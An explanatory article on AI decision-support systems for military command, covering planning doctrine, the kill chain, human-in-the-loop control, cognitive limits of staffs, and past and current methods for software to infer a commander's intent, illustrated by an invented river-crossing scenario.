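# AI decision support for military commanders: reading intent, recommending courses of action and assigning weapons

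## What is a command decision-support system?

A command decision-support system is software that analyses information and offers options to a military commander, who makes the decision. Armed forces use such systems to keep track of their own units and the enemy's, compare plans, organise supply and match weapons with targets. The simplest ones are old, and air-defence crews have long had computers that help them pick out objects in the sky. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. These simple programs follow fixed rules, so the same input always produces the same output. Newer systems add models trained on large amounts of data. These models can find a vehicle in drone footage or draft a plan in ordinary English. The best known of the newer systems is the Maven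 Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled command and targeting platform.

In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) reviewed a range of largely American systems and sorted their proposed uses into three categories: awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. Awareness includes mapping the forces on both sides and noticing odd ship movements. Planning and execution includes resupply, target selection and drafting plans. Prediction ranges from estimating when a machine will need repair to estimating the chance that a plan will succeed or a war will break out. The researchers want extra scrutiny for predictions that don't rest on well-understood physical laws, so a forecast of an enemy commander's next move would need more scrutiny than a forecast of where a missile will land.

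### Command, intent and the staff

This software supports an activity formally called command and control. The U.S. Army's manual on the subject, *Mission Command* (2019), defines it as the authority and direction that a properly appointed commander exercises over the forces under his or her command. NATO's definition is nearly the same. *AI in Military C2-Systems*, by van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues, notes that scholars often object that it is circular, and quotes an alternative by the researchers Carol McCann and Ross Pigeau, who define command and control as establishing common intent in order to achieve coordinated action. Their definition is more helpful for judging software, because a headquarters with excellent maps and fast radios may still fail if its units understand the goal differently.

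Plans break down and radios fail, so a commander also has to tell subordinates what the plan is for. The commander's intent explains this in three parts. The purpose gives the broader reason for the operation and ties it to what the higher commander wants. The key tasks are what the force as a whole must do, regardless of which unit does them. The end state describes the conditions the commander wants at the end of the operation for the enemy, the ground, the civilians and the commander's own troops. According to the U.S. Army manual, commanders write this statement personally, keep it to a brief paragraph, and word it so that soldiers two levels down can remember it. It guides the choice of plan and then limits how far subordinates may depart from orders during the fighting. Doctrine requires them to act on the intent when the orders no longer fit the situation. The manual's example is the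 American landing in Sicily in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots blew paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions and telephone lines they found, without stopping to regroup.

In an invented example, a battalion commander with about six hundred soldiers receives this order from brigade: "Hold the river crossing for twelve hours from 0600 so that the rest of the brigade can get across. Keep the bridge usable." There is one bridge. The battalion has three infantry companies, a platoon of engineers and a few small drones, and it can call on the brigade's artillery. Enemy armour is somewhere to the east. The purpose, to get the rest of the brigade across, is clear enough, and so are the key tasks. The end state is only partly defined, because the order doesn't specify whether "usable" means usable by tanks or by trucks, or whether the bridge still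 matters after 1800. An officer who knows the brigade commander will guess the answers or ask.

Staff officers do most of the detailed work for a commander. Grouped by subject (intelligence, operations, supply, communications and so on), they collect information, draft plans, write the orders and follow what happens. In larger headquarters they also divide the work by time. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a paper on planning for large-scale combat, describes the arrangement in a US division, a formation of ten thousand soldiers or more. One cell controls the current fight, a second prepares the next one, and a third plans what comes after that. The third cell produces a schedule by day, which the second refines into blocks of two or four hours. The Army allots only nine people to the third cell and five to the second, which has to borrow specialists from elsewhere in the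 headquarters.

### From mission to order

US Army staffs plan by a set routine, the military decision-making process. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a reference guide for staff officers, describes it as an iterative method for understanding a mission, developing a course of action and producing an order. A course of action is one candidate plan, stating who does what, where, when and why. The process has seven steps, whose names appear in order in an older manual, the U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*:

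1. Receipt of mission: the staff gathers maps and the higher headquarters' order, and estimates how much time it has.
2. Mission analysis: it works out what the order demands, what it knows, what it is assuming and what limits apply.
3. Course-of-action development: it drafts several candidate plans.
4. Course-of-action analysis: it wargames each plan, move by move, against the enemy's likely reactions.
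5. Course-of-action comparison: it sets the plans side by side against agreed criteria.
6. Course-of-action approval: the commander chooses one, perhaps with changes.
7. Orders production: the staff writes the plan up as orders, in the army's standard five paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, command and signal).

Much of a staff's work consists of small inferences. The U.S. Army guide teaches a three-column drill of fact, deduction and conclusion. In its example, a brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel on hand, which means it can manoeuvre for only another 24 hours. The staff should therefore request 400,000 more gallons and fix a line where the advance will halt if the fuel does not come. A staff makes hundreds of such inferences under time pressure, and it skips steps. Harrell reports that in exercises, observers typically see staffs go straight from drafting a plan to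 targeting, without wargaming it.

Before a candidate plan reaches that wargame, it should pass five tests, including feasibility, acceptability and suitability. A plan is feasible if the battalion has the time, space and means to carry it out. At the river crossing, a minefield that takes eight hours to lay is not feasible if the enemy tanks are four hours away. A plan is acceptable if the gain justifies the losses and the risk. It is suitable if it accomplishes the mission within the commander's intent. Blowing up the bridge would stop the enemy armour but would not be suitable.

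The other two tests are easier to state than to enforce. Candidate plans must be distinguishable, which means that they differ from each other, according to the summary of the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired major who has taught the process, describes staffs that habitually produce the plan their commander has already asked for, plus "two throwaways". A plan must also be complete, covering every task. In *Planning*, Pitts (2025) recalls the last rehearsal for a night attack in which four companies were to use the same road. When a company commander asked in what order they would march, nobody had decided.

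Computers are well suited to checking feasibility, which is largely arithmetic, and completeness, which is largely a checklist. Suitability and acceptability are harder to test because someone must first tell the program what the commander wants and what losses or risks are too great.

### The kill chain, and weapons that select targets themselves

The kill chain runs alongside the planning process and is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the effect. American forces usually divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a drone over the eastern road picks up something that might be a tank (find). The staff works out what it is and exactly where it is (fix), and keeps it in view as it moves (track). Someone chooses a weapon and gets approval to use it (target), the artillery fires (engage), and the drone goes back to look at the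 result (assess). Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that militaries could use decision-support systems at every stage of targeting.

Software can therefore be used in nearly the whole kill chain without being an autonomous weapon, which, once activated by a person, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Governments have debated autonomous weapons at the United Nations for years but have paid much less attention to advisory software. A decision-support system gives its output to a person, who may ignore it, whereas an autonomous weapon's output triggers the strike. Probasco and colleagues make a similar distinction, excluding from their review the guidance of a missile in its final seconds and the control of drone swarms.

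Some products do more than advise. The same review describes demonstrations in which a single chatbot identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts courses of action and then sends digital commands to an unmanned vehicle. Only the last of these functions goes beyond advice, so it makes more sense to classify each function than the product as a whole.

With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. If the software proposes shelling the tank, nothing happens until an officer agrees. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a gun guarding the bridge fires at incoming drones unless its operator intervenes. (A human *out of* the loop can neither approve nor stop the action.) Both phrases describe who can permit or stop an action, but not whether that person has the time or knowledge to judge it. Nadibaidze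 and colleagues have a similar worry about the word "support", which implies that the software strengthens the human role. They see many cases where the software appears to diminish that role.

### The chain from data to assessment

Military writers often describe command as a cycle. The most famous version (observe, orient, decide, act) comes from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, who argued that whoever completes the cycle faster than the opponent gains the advantage. Van Rijn and colleagues prefer a NATO model for studying AI because it divides Boyd's broad stages into smaller parts, which makes it easier to see what a given technology would do. An even finer division is useful for examining the software itself, because it uses different techniques at different points.

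Command decision-support systems rely mainly on four techniques. Computer vision recognises objects in images. Rules are if-then statements written by a programmer or a specialist. Optimisation searches many possible routes or allocations for the one that scores best within stated limits. A large language model, trained on vast amounts of text, produces text in answer to a request. The systems also use data fusion, which merges reports from several sensors so that three sightings of the same tank appear on the map as one tank.

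Outsiders know little about how the products combine these techniques. Probasco and colleagues had no exact information about the inner workings of the systems they reviewed. A composite system, at work on the river crossing, might look like this:

| Link | What the staff sees | What the staff must supply | Usual technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in | Drone video, radar, unit reports and fuel states, with the age of each | Which sources to connect, and which to distrust | Rules for converting formats; language model for written reports |
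| Picture of the situation | A map with the battalion, the bridge and suspected enemy vehicles, each with a confidence score | Confirmation or correction of doubtful sightings | Computer vision; data fusion |
| Reading of intent | The order restated as goals and limits: hold until 1800, no damage to the bridge | Corrections, priorities, anything the order left unsaid | Language model; rules |
| Options | Two or three courses of action on the map, with timings and estimated losses | Planning limits and criteria for comparison | Language model for drafting; optimisation for routes and timings; rules for checking |
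| Choice | The options side by side, scored against the criteria | The commander's decision to accept, amend or reject | Simple weighted scoring |
| Tasking | Draft orders for each company and proposed pairings of weapons with targets | Approval by someone with the authority to give it | Language model or templates for orders; optimisation for pairings |
| Assessment | Progress against the plan, state of the bridge, results of strikes | A judgement whether to carry on or plan again | Computer vision for damage; rules for alerts |

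Each link depends on the ones before it. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, an account of work on a new command network, says that models are only as good as the data they can take in, and that data, computing power and network connections vary widely between tactical settings. A computer vision model may also fail in surroundings unlike those in its training images. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software trained to spot flooded buildings from the air in Houston, which might then do badly in Germany. At the river, a detector trained on tanks in open desert may miss one under wet trees. If that tank never reaches the map, none of the options will account for it, however well the later links work.

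Reading intent is the newest link and probably the least settled. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, an experimental planning tool that lets officers show what they want by drawing on a shared map. Its programme manager, Amar Marathe, regards communicating intent clearly to machines as a major scientific hurdle. The effects of a mistake in reading intent appear later, at tasking. An optimiser applies only the limits that someone has entered. If nobody has translated "keep the bridge usable" into a limit on where shells may fall, the best-scoring fire plan may well put some of them on the bridge.

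Human involvement also varies from step to step. An officer approves each strike, but the software classifies thousands of patches of pixels as vehicles or shadows without anyone approving each result. A headquarters can truthfully say that a human is in the loop at the moment of firing, even though software alone chose which objects went on the target list.

The results of assessment feed back into planning. Suppose a drone image at 1100 shows a hole in the bridge deck. The system can raise an alert and estimate the size of the hole, but an engineer has to judge whether trucks can still cross. If they can't, the staff goes back to the options with seven hours left to hold.

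## How much can a commander and staff take in?

Headquarters now receive more images, signals and reports than their staffs can examine, and the people who build and buy decision-support software usually give this as the reason for having it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites an estimate from Maxar, a commercial satellite company. Maxar's chief technology officer told the centre in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day's imagery from the company's satellites. At that rate, Maxar would need about 31,000 analysts to keep up. The Pentagon's own drones and satellites collect far more, and during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage.

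The Maxar figure is hard to apply to a particular headquarters. CSIS doesn't explain how Maxar calculated it, and it covers all the imagery, needed or not. The battalion at the river crossing cares about only a few square kilometres. A program that discards empty frames would remove most of the 85 years, but it would be useful only if it kept the frames that show a tank under the trees.

Staffs also lose time before any analysis begins. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven (the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System), said in March 2026 that before such software people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. This is his own estimate, and he has a commercial interest in the subject. *I helped build the Pentagon’s AI transformation* (Cukor, 2026) lists him as president of TWG AI, an AI strategy firm. The general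 complaint is still credible. According to CSIS, US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 separate data sources in 2024, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalls people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

Kase, Hung and colleagues (2022), most of them at the US Army's laboratory, go further. In *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning*, they write that synchronising everything in a modern operation is becoming difficult "to the point of humanly impossible", though they don't measure this. Psychologists have measured some of the underlying limits, but rarely in soldiers.

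### Memory, vigilance and confidence

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), the best-known work on memory limits, reviews other people's experiments. In one, a researcher read lists aloud, one item per second, and asked people to repeat them. They recalled about nine binary digits (ones and zeros), but only about five words drawn at random from a set of a thousand. Miller compared how much information such lists contain, measured in bits. A bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives. Seven decimal digits, which people can typically recall, carry about 23 bits, and one random word carries about 10. If memory held a fixed amount of information, people should have recalled only two or three words. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a roughly fixed number of "chunks", or familiar units, however much information each one contains.

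People can therefore remember more by building bigger chunks. One experimenter, Sidney Smith, practised renaming groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5, until he could repeat about 40 binary digits without error. Similarly, a map symbol for a tank company lets a staff officer remember one item instead of a dozen vehicles. This is a good argument for software that merges reports into a single picture, but a symbol based on three doubtful sightings may look just like one based on thirty good ones.

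Later work put the number of chunks lower. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2000) collected experiments in which people could not easily regroup the items, for instance because too many appeared at once or they had to keep repeating an irrelevant word. The average was about four chunks, with a range of three to five. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports a later experiment by Chen and Cowan in which people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whatever the length of the list. Cowan lists seven opposing views, including that memory is limited by time rather than space, and *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a continuing debate over how to define and measure the limit.

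It would be too quick to conclude that a commander can consider only four things. Cowan leaves out tasks in which the display stays visible during recall, since people can simply look again, and a commander with a map on the wall can do so too. But Cowan also leaves out tasks in which people must keep updating what they hold, and for a different reason: the updating itself uses up capacity. Comparing each new item with the one three places back is already difficult. A headquarters in a moving battle seems closer to that second case. (Even before any fighting, staff in Air Force trials forgot parts of their briefing.)

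Attention also fades during long watches. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the practical aim was to establish the best length for a shift. Mackworth had people watch a six-inch pointer that moved round a blank dial in regular steps and report when it occasionally made a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, mentions a watch of 40 to 50 minutes during which response times also lengthened, and an interruption after 40 minutes helped.

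A soldier watching the drone feed of the eastern road for twelve hours has much the same job as Mackworth's volunteers, who watched for a pointer to jump. A computer vision model does not get tired, but somebody still has to check its output. As the model improves, its mistakes become rarer, and checking it becomes more like the volunteers' task.

Even if the staff could read everything, its confidence might grow more than its judgement improved. In Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, received the life history of a real man in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Between the first and last instalments, average confidence rose from 33 to 53 percent, while average accuracy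 rose only from 26 to 28 percent, when guessing would have scored 20. This was a single case with questions the judges could barely answer, and some military information, such as a clear photograph of a tank column, may settle the question it bears on. The result applies best to the many reports headquarters receive that add detail without bearing on the decision.

### Choosing without comparing everything

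Ten years before Oskamp, the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon asked how people make decisions under limits like these. The standard theory of rational choice assumed that a person lists every alternative, works out the consequences of each, puts a value on them and picks the highest. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) objected that people have neither the knowledge nor the computing capacity to do this. It proposed instead that a person decides what would be good enough, called the aspiration level, and takes the first option that reaches it. The level falls if acceptable options are scarce and rises if they are plentiful. Simon later called this "satisficing", and his alternative to the standard theory became known as bounded rationality.

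A commander can set a minimum acceptable level for each goal instead of converting every goal to a single scale. At the river, the commander might require that the bridge still carries tanks, that the battalion holds until 1800 and that one company stays in reserve, then accept the first plan that meets all three requirements. The commander doesn't have to decide how many casualties the bridge is worth unless no plan meets them all.

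A rule of stopping early works well only if good options come up early. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced people often do think of good options early. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a report for the US Army by Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, describes a study of fire crew commanders. According to a first-person account of the research published by the USDA Forest Service, the commanders had about 20 years' experience, and the researchers asked about their most difficult cases. In these cases, the fire and the way to handle it changed five times on average, and the commanders made about 80 percent of their decisions in less than a minute. They insisted that they never made decisions and simply followed procedures, but in each case they had quickly thought of one option, evaluated it and gone ahead if it seemed viable.

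This led to the recognition-primed decision model, in which a commander recognises a situation as typical of a kind met before and thinks of a typical response. The commander imagines carrying it out and, if that reveals a problem, alters the response or tries the next one, without comparing several at once. Gary Klein writes in *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a short statement on his website, that the model's most critical claim is that experience can make the first option considered a plausible one. His later work with chess players supports this, since the first moves they thought of were much better than a random legal move.

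The evidence for applying this to war is weaker. The fire commanders were recalling their cases afterwards, and may have considered options they didn't remember. They had also dealt with a great many fires, whereas few battalion commanders have defended even one bridge against tanks. An enemy may also disguise its actions to mislead a commander, a problem that fire commanders don't face.

Klein and John Schmitt developed a planning method from the model. *The Recognition-Primed Decision Model* reports that Peter Thunholm tested it with military planners against the Swedish Army's version of the standard planning process. Planning tempo rose by about 20 percent, which would cut a ten-hour job to roughly eight hours and twenty minutes. Thunholm found the plans somewhat bolder and better adapted to the situation, and the Swedish Army adopted a variant of the method. Bolder plans aren't necessarily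 better, but the time saved suggests that staffs spend some of their time on comparisons that don't affect the choice. Brender's staffs, who drafted the commander's favourite plan plus "two throwaways", may have been following Klein's model while producing the documents that a different model requires.

### Ten options, or three hundred

Software can draft ten courses of action or three hundred, but the commander and staff still have to judge them. Scoring ten options against five criteria takes 50 judgements, and scoring three hundred takes 1,500. Comparing every option with every other takes 45 comparisons for ten options and 44,850 for three hundred. Even at one minute each, reading three hundred plans would take five hours, when the battalion has to hold the bridge for only twelve.

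A commander given a long list of options will look at only the first few, so whoever wrote the scoring formula will in effect have rejected the rest. With ten options the commander could read them all, but Cowan's figures suggest that most people would cut the list to three or four before weighing anything carefully. Judging several criteria at once is a further problem. In experiments that Miller describes, listeners who judged only the pitch of a tone could sort it reliably into about six classes. Listeners who rated six properties at once could distinguish about 150 kinds of tone, but they judged each property less accurately. Judging plans differs from judging tones, and officers can consider the criteria one at a time. But if they judge speed, losses, surprise and supply together from a crowded screen, they should expect less accurate judgments of each.

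Kase and colleagues want the interface to show a small list of optimal and near-optimal strategies, with explanations. They point out that the software, too, may choose wrongly when it has many nearly equal options and poor information. Simon's rule suggests one way to produce a small list. The program can search thousands of plans, discard any that fall below the commander's stated minimums and show a few of the rest. The results depend on those minimums, which will not include a requirement the commander thought too obvious to mention.

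Klein's model suggests that a commander who already has a plan in mind may gain little from seeing nine others, and a good deal from a program that runs that plan against likely enemy moves and shows where it fails. Such a program would also restore the wargaming that, according to Harrell, hurried staffs tend to skip. There is still a case for showing at least one very different plan, because a commander can mistake a new situation for a familiar one. An officer who trained against tanks may see an armoured attack where the main threat is now drones, and more experience of tank battles will not correct the mistake.

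### Missing and false information

All of these remedies can work only if the data contain the answer. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) argued that American intelligence had relevant signals before the Japanese attack of 1941 but lost them among irrelevant ones. Better filtering might have helped in that case. In 1944, however, the Allies deliberately misled the German high command. Double agents, dummy equipment and false radio traffic indicated that the main landing would come near Calais, and Germany kept strong forces there for weeks after the landings in Normandy. German analysts could have processed their reports faster and still reached the same conclusion.

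Kase and colleagues, who favour more AI in planning, accept that this difficulty applies to machines too. They note that AI programs had their famous successes in games such as chess and Go, where the program has complete information about the state of play. In war the information is incomplete and sometimes deliberately false, which makes it hard to calculate the risk and reward of any action, or to estimate how an opponent would calculate them. They think humans excel in such uncertain situations, though the results from Oskamp's judges are a reason not to assume this.

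The river crossing shows how more information can make matters worse. Suppose the commander thinks the main attack is equally likely to come from the east or the north. Then a report arrives of armour on the eastern road, which is twice as likely if the attack is coming from the east. The odds move from 1:1 to 2:1, or a probability of 67 percent. Five independent reports of the same strength would move the odds to 32:1, or 97 percent. But if all five come from different sensors looking at the same convoy, and the doubt is about what the convoy means, they should count as one report. A staff that counts them separately will be 97 percent sure on evidence that justifies only 67 percent. If the enemy would have sent a decoy convoy down that road wherever the real attack was coming from, the reports are equally likely either way, and the correct figure is still 50 percent. Processing the reports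 faster would not change these figures, but software that merges the five reports into one convoy would at least prevent the double counting.

The claim that capacity is the bottleneck is convincing for searching imagery, collecting data from 179 sources and checking fuel and timings. It is much less convincing for a battalion with a few small drones, which is more likely to have too little information than too much, or for any commander trying to work out what an enemy intends. Processing can still help detect cheap deception. An inflatable tank may fool an ordinary camera, but it gives off no engine heat, so a system that compares the camera image with a thermal one can flag the difference. The battalion can make this comparison only if someone has already positioned a thermal camera over the road.

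## How does software work out what a commander intends?

A program can discard an irrelevant report or a bad plan only if it has some record of what the commander is trying to achieve. Engineers call obtaining that record intent recognition, which means inferring a person's goal from words, sketches or actions. They use the same term for inferring what an enemy is about to do. The techniques overlap, but the jobs are very different because a battalion's own commander wants the software to get it right and can correct its mistakes, while an enemy commander hides the real plan and may stage evidence for a false one.

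### Why intent leaves so much out

The instruction "keep the bridge usable" leaves unclear whether the bridge must carry tanks or only trucks, and what should happen after 1800. It also doesn't specify how much the bridge matters relative to other goals. The battalion might have to lose a company to save it, or might do better to blow it up than let enemy tanks cross.

A longer order could settle all this, but it would take longer to write and read, and its details would go out of date sooner. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) traces the reliance on a short statement of intent to the nineteenth century, when armies grew beyond a million men and outgrew their means of communication. The Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke responded by selecting and training officers to be so alike that they could predict each other's actions without exchanging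 messages. A short order was enough for them because they already agreed on most of what it left out.

*An Intelligent Interface-Agent Framework for Supervisory Command and Control* (Wood, Zaientz and colleagues, 2004), which describes an interface for commanding robots, notes that people often convey only their intent to each other, and that this is often enough. The recipient adds what he or she knows of the situation, or asks for more information, and turns the result into a plan. Experienced soldiers do this almost directly. The automated systems of 2004 could not, so operators had to specify every detail, which made controlling robots very laborious. Language models can now supply plausible common sense on almost any subject, but they still lack what an officer learns in three years under the same brigade commander, unless someone has written it down.

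### Inferring goals from a pilot's actions

Early military systems inferred intent from what people did, without asking them to explain it. Pilot's Associate, a US Air Force project of the 1980s, was meant to give fighter pilots software that acted like a capable crew member. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes it as one of the three main applications of Strategic Computing, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Strategic Computing spent more than $1 billion, promised more than it delivered and faded away in the early 1990s, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The idea of an associate outlasted it. Merkel (1987) had already considered how to adapt the technology to helicopters in *Rotorcraft Applications of DARPA's Pilot's Associate*, and the US Army later paid for a five-year, $80 million programme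 to do so, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate.

*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Christopher Miller, 1999) explains how the program worked. It held a network of all the tasks the crew could carry out in the aircraft, and alternative ways of doing each one. Before take-off, specialists arranged these tasks to match the mission plan. During the flight, the program compared the pilots' actions and outside events with the conditions that start or finish each task, to keep a running list of what the crew was doing and would do next. When the actions no longer fitted the plan, the crew intent estimator compared them with templates, stored patterns of behaviour typical of other tasks. If one fitted, the estimator updated the list, and the cockpit displays changed to match.

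Suppose soldiers on the ground fire rifles at the helicopter. Its sensors can't detect the rifle fire, but the pilot swerves, turns the weapons and starts talking on the radio. The estimator infers that the crew has begun "actions on contact", the drill for meeting an unexpected enemy. The map then drops its navigation symbols and shows threats. Four small lit buttons on each pilot's panel showed the current inferences: the overall mission, the pilot's task, the copilot's task and the software's own task. The pilots could press a button to correct a wrong inference.

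In February and March 1998, eight pilots in four crews flew the system in a Boeing simulator, after about eleven hours of simulator training each. The engineers had time and money to implement intent estimation for only one task, actions on contact. Afterwards the pilots rated how often the estimator had recognised that task when it should have, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The average was 4.15, slightly above "frequently". They also rated how often it had wrongly announced the task when they meant to fly on past the threat, and the average was 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then". These ratings are eight pilots' opinions about one task, and Miller had not yet finished analysing the measured performance.

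The pilots nevertheless liked the system. They rated the buttons between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, and all eight left every automatic display function on during their full missions, although they could have switched them off. Miller concludes that pilots will accept an imperfect reading of their intent, and suggests that the buttons and the predictability of the displays may have helped. That is plausible, because a pilot could see a wrong inference at a glance, while an error in a forty-page plan would be harder to find.

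The engineers set out to correct one of the estimator's faults, its poor performance during deliberate attacks. A crew making a planned attack manoeuvres, searches and aims much as a surprised crew does, so the same actions can fit two templates. The problem would be worse at the river. The battalion commander would send engineers to the bridge and a company to the eastern road whether preparing to defend the bridge or to demolish it, so a program might infer the wrong task. The moves also don't show whether tanks must be able to cross, whether the bridge matters after 1800 or how many casualties it is worth. Templates are also more practical for helicopter crews, because the army has worked out their procedures in great detail. A battalion commander improvises more, so fewer of the commander's actions would match a template.

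### Sketches and speech

Officers planning on a map draw and talk, which gives software much more information to interpret. DARPA tried to use this in Deep Green, a programme it opened to industry in July 2007. Washington Technology's *DARPA seeks industry ideas for 'Deep Green'* (2007) reports that the agency wanted to help commanders think ahead and notice when a plan was going wrong, so that they would rarely run out of options. According to Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*, a component named Sketch to Plan would convert a commander's drawing and spoken comments into a plan. Another, Crystal Ball, would follow the battle, estimate which possible futures were becoming more likely and call up Sketch to Plan when the commander needed new options. Although Sketch to Plan started from the officer's own idea, DARPA also meant to fund work on machine-generated courses of action,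 which it acknowledged leaders in the field generally didn't want, according to Defense Industry Daily.

AFCEA, an American association for military communications, said the software would infer the intent behind the drawing "in the future". Colonel Surdu, the programme's manager, told the association that "visualization happens in a commander's head, not on a screen".

DARPA's contractors built a quick and fairly reliable way to enter a plan. The software company Adapx supplied the speech and symbol recognition in the first two phases. Army Technology's *DARPA seeks speech, sketch interfaces for C2 systems* reports that Adapx won a third-phase contract to build the interface for turning sketches into plans. Shephard Media's *DARPA draws upon Adapx for C2 solution* values the contract at $1.8 million. An officer drew a line on the map and said "company boundary". The software matched the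 strokes against stored symbols and the sound against a list of military terms, then kept the pair that made sense together. If a drawing showed three objects, for instance, the officer had probably said "boats" and not "boat".

In a 2008 evaluation for DARPA, the sketch recogniser alone identified 73 percent of symbols correctly, and adding speech raised this to 96 percent. In a later trial by the developers, 12 soldiers who already knew the Army's standard planning system entered units and map symbols 235 percent faster with the new interface, after half an hour's training. Even at 96 percent accuracy, if errors are independent, the software will get every symbol right in only about one in five plans with 40 symbols. Wrong symbols are visible on the map, so the officer can correct most of them.

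The program also suggested tasks. For example, it suggested a resupply run when a supply unit was beside a supply route, and the planner could accept or reject the suggestion. The developers said they were not trying to recognise the whole plan.

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2012), a budget document, attributes part of a drop in spending to the completion of Deep Green, so the programme seems to have finished rather than been cancelled. Army and Marine Corps laboratories adopted its drawing interface for planning exercises. Wider use was harder because the Pentagon sets the budgets of its main command systems years ahead, and a new tool has to displace something already in them.

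An officer could circle the river bridge on the map and say "no-fire area". The software would then record exactly where the battalion's own artillery must not shoot, which helps keep the bridge usable. It would not record that the deck must still carry a tank after an enemy shell has hit it. The officer could also state a time limit, but only after working out whether the bridge mattered after 1800. A sketch conveys places and units well, but it can't show reasons or acceptable losses.

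### Formal order languages

Another approach is to restrict the language until a program can process every sentence. US Army researchers began work on Battle Management Language around 2001, largely because headquarters wrote their orders in free text during computer-simulated exercises, and human operators had to retype them for the simulated units. Battle Management Language used a fixed vocabulary and grammar so that each order had a single reading. An international version followed, and in 2020 the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization approved a successor, C2SIM. It gives command systems, simulations and robots a common format for orders, reports and the starting positions of units.

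Such a language divides an order into fields, roughly as follows:

| Field | Entry for the river crossing |
|---|---|
| Who | The battalion |
| What | Hold |
| Where | The crossing, as map coordinates |
| When | Start 0600, end 1800 |
| Why | To enable another task, "brigade crosses river" |

The last field links to another task, so a program can reason about purpose in a limited way. If the brigade finishes crossing at 1500, the program can flag that the reason for holding no longer applies. Michael Hieb and Ulrich Schade, who developed a grammar for these orders, also proposed using it to write the commander's intent, with expressions for the purpose, the key tasks and the end state.

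"Keep the bridge usable" doesn't fit so easily. The staff would have to turn it into something like "bridge carries vehicles of 70 tonnes, 0600 to 1800". If the form requires a weight and an end time, the program can detect when either is missing, but someone then has to supply it. If a captain enters 1800 because the rest of the order ends then, the guess will look like an instruction from brigade, and every program that receives the order will treat it as one. It is harder still to specify what the battalion should sacrifice for the bridge, because no one can list all the possible trade-offs in advance.

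### Requests in plain language

A large language model accepts the brigade commander's order as written. The staff can ask it to restate the order as goals and limits, or go straight to a plan. McDowell and colleagues imagine officers who describe an objective, set limits and correct the result in ordinary words, for example "approach from the opposite direction to avoid being seen". Because this correction includes its reason, a capable model could also reject the new route if it were just as exposed, which a program that only reversed the arrow on the map would not do. Their paper presents a vision of future headquarters, including accounts by fictional soldiers, and does not test the method. COA-GPT, the experimental Army planning tool, already revises its plans from a commander's comments.

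A language model produces text that is likely to follow the text it has received, so it may fill gaps in an order with plausible guesses. Asked what "keep the bridge usable" requires, a model might well answer that the bridge must carry all brigade vehicles until 1800. That is a sensible guess, probably the one a new lieutenant would make, but it is worded as confidently as the parts of the answer that restate the order. The reader cannot tell which parts are guesses, whereas the order language at least shows an empty field where information is missing.

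Designers can reduce this problem by making the model label each limit as stated, inferred or unknown, and quote the words it is based on. "Hold until 1800" is stated, since the order gives a start time and a duration. "The bridge must carry tanks" is inferred because the brigade has tanks. Whether the bridge matters after 1800 is unknown. An ordinary program can then check that the quoted words occur in the order. It can't check whether the brigade commander meant what the model inferred, and the model may also apply the wrong label.

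### Read-backs and clarifying questions

Armies dealt with misread orders long before they had computers. In the US Army, a subordinate commander who receives an order explains it and its purpose back to the superior before planning, and later briefs the superior on how he or she means to carry it out. McDowell and colleagues suggest that repetition, restating ideas and giving the same message in several forms became common in headquarters because they keep people's understanding aligned under stress. They also warn that projects to add new technology often try to replace these practices. A program that turns a brigade's order into finished company orders in one minute saves time, but it also removes several chances for somebody to correct a misunderstanding.

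A read-back has to state the consequences of an order, because repeating "keep the bridge usable" over the radio will reveal only a misheard word. A more useful read-back would be: "Tanks can cross until 1800. We will not shell within 200 metres of the bridge. If the enemy reaches it, we will blow it up." A brigade commander who wants the bridge intact whatever happens will object to the last sentence at once. Software can write such a summary from its own list of goals and limits, which gives the commander something like the lit buttons in the helicopter. The summary must come from the same list that the planning program will use. If a language model writes it separately, the commander may approve one interpretation while the planner works from another.

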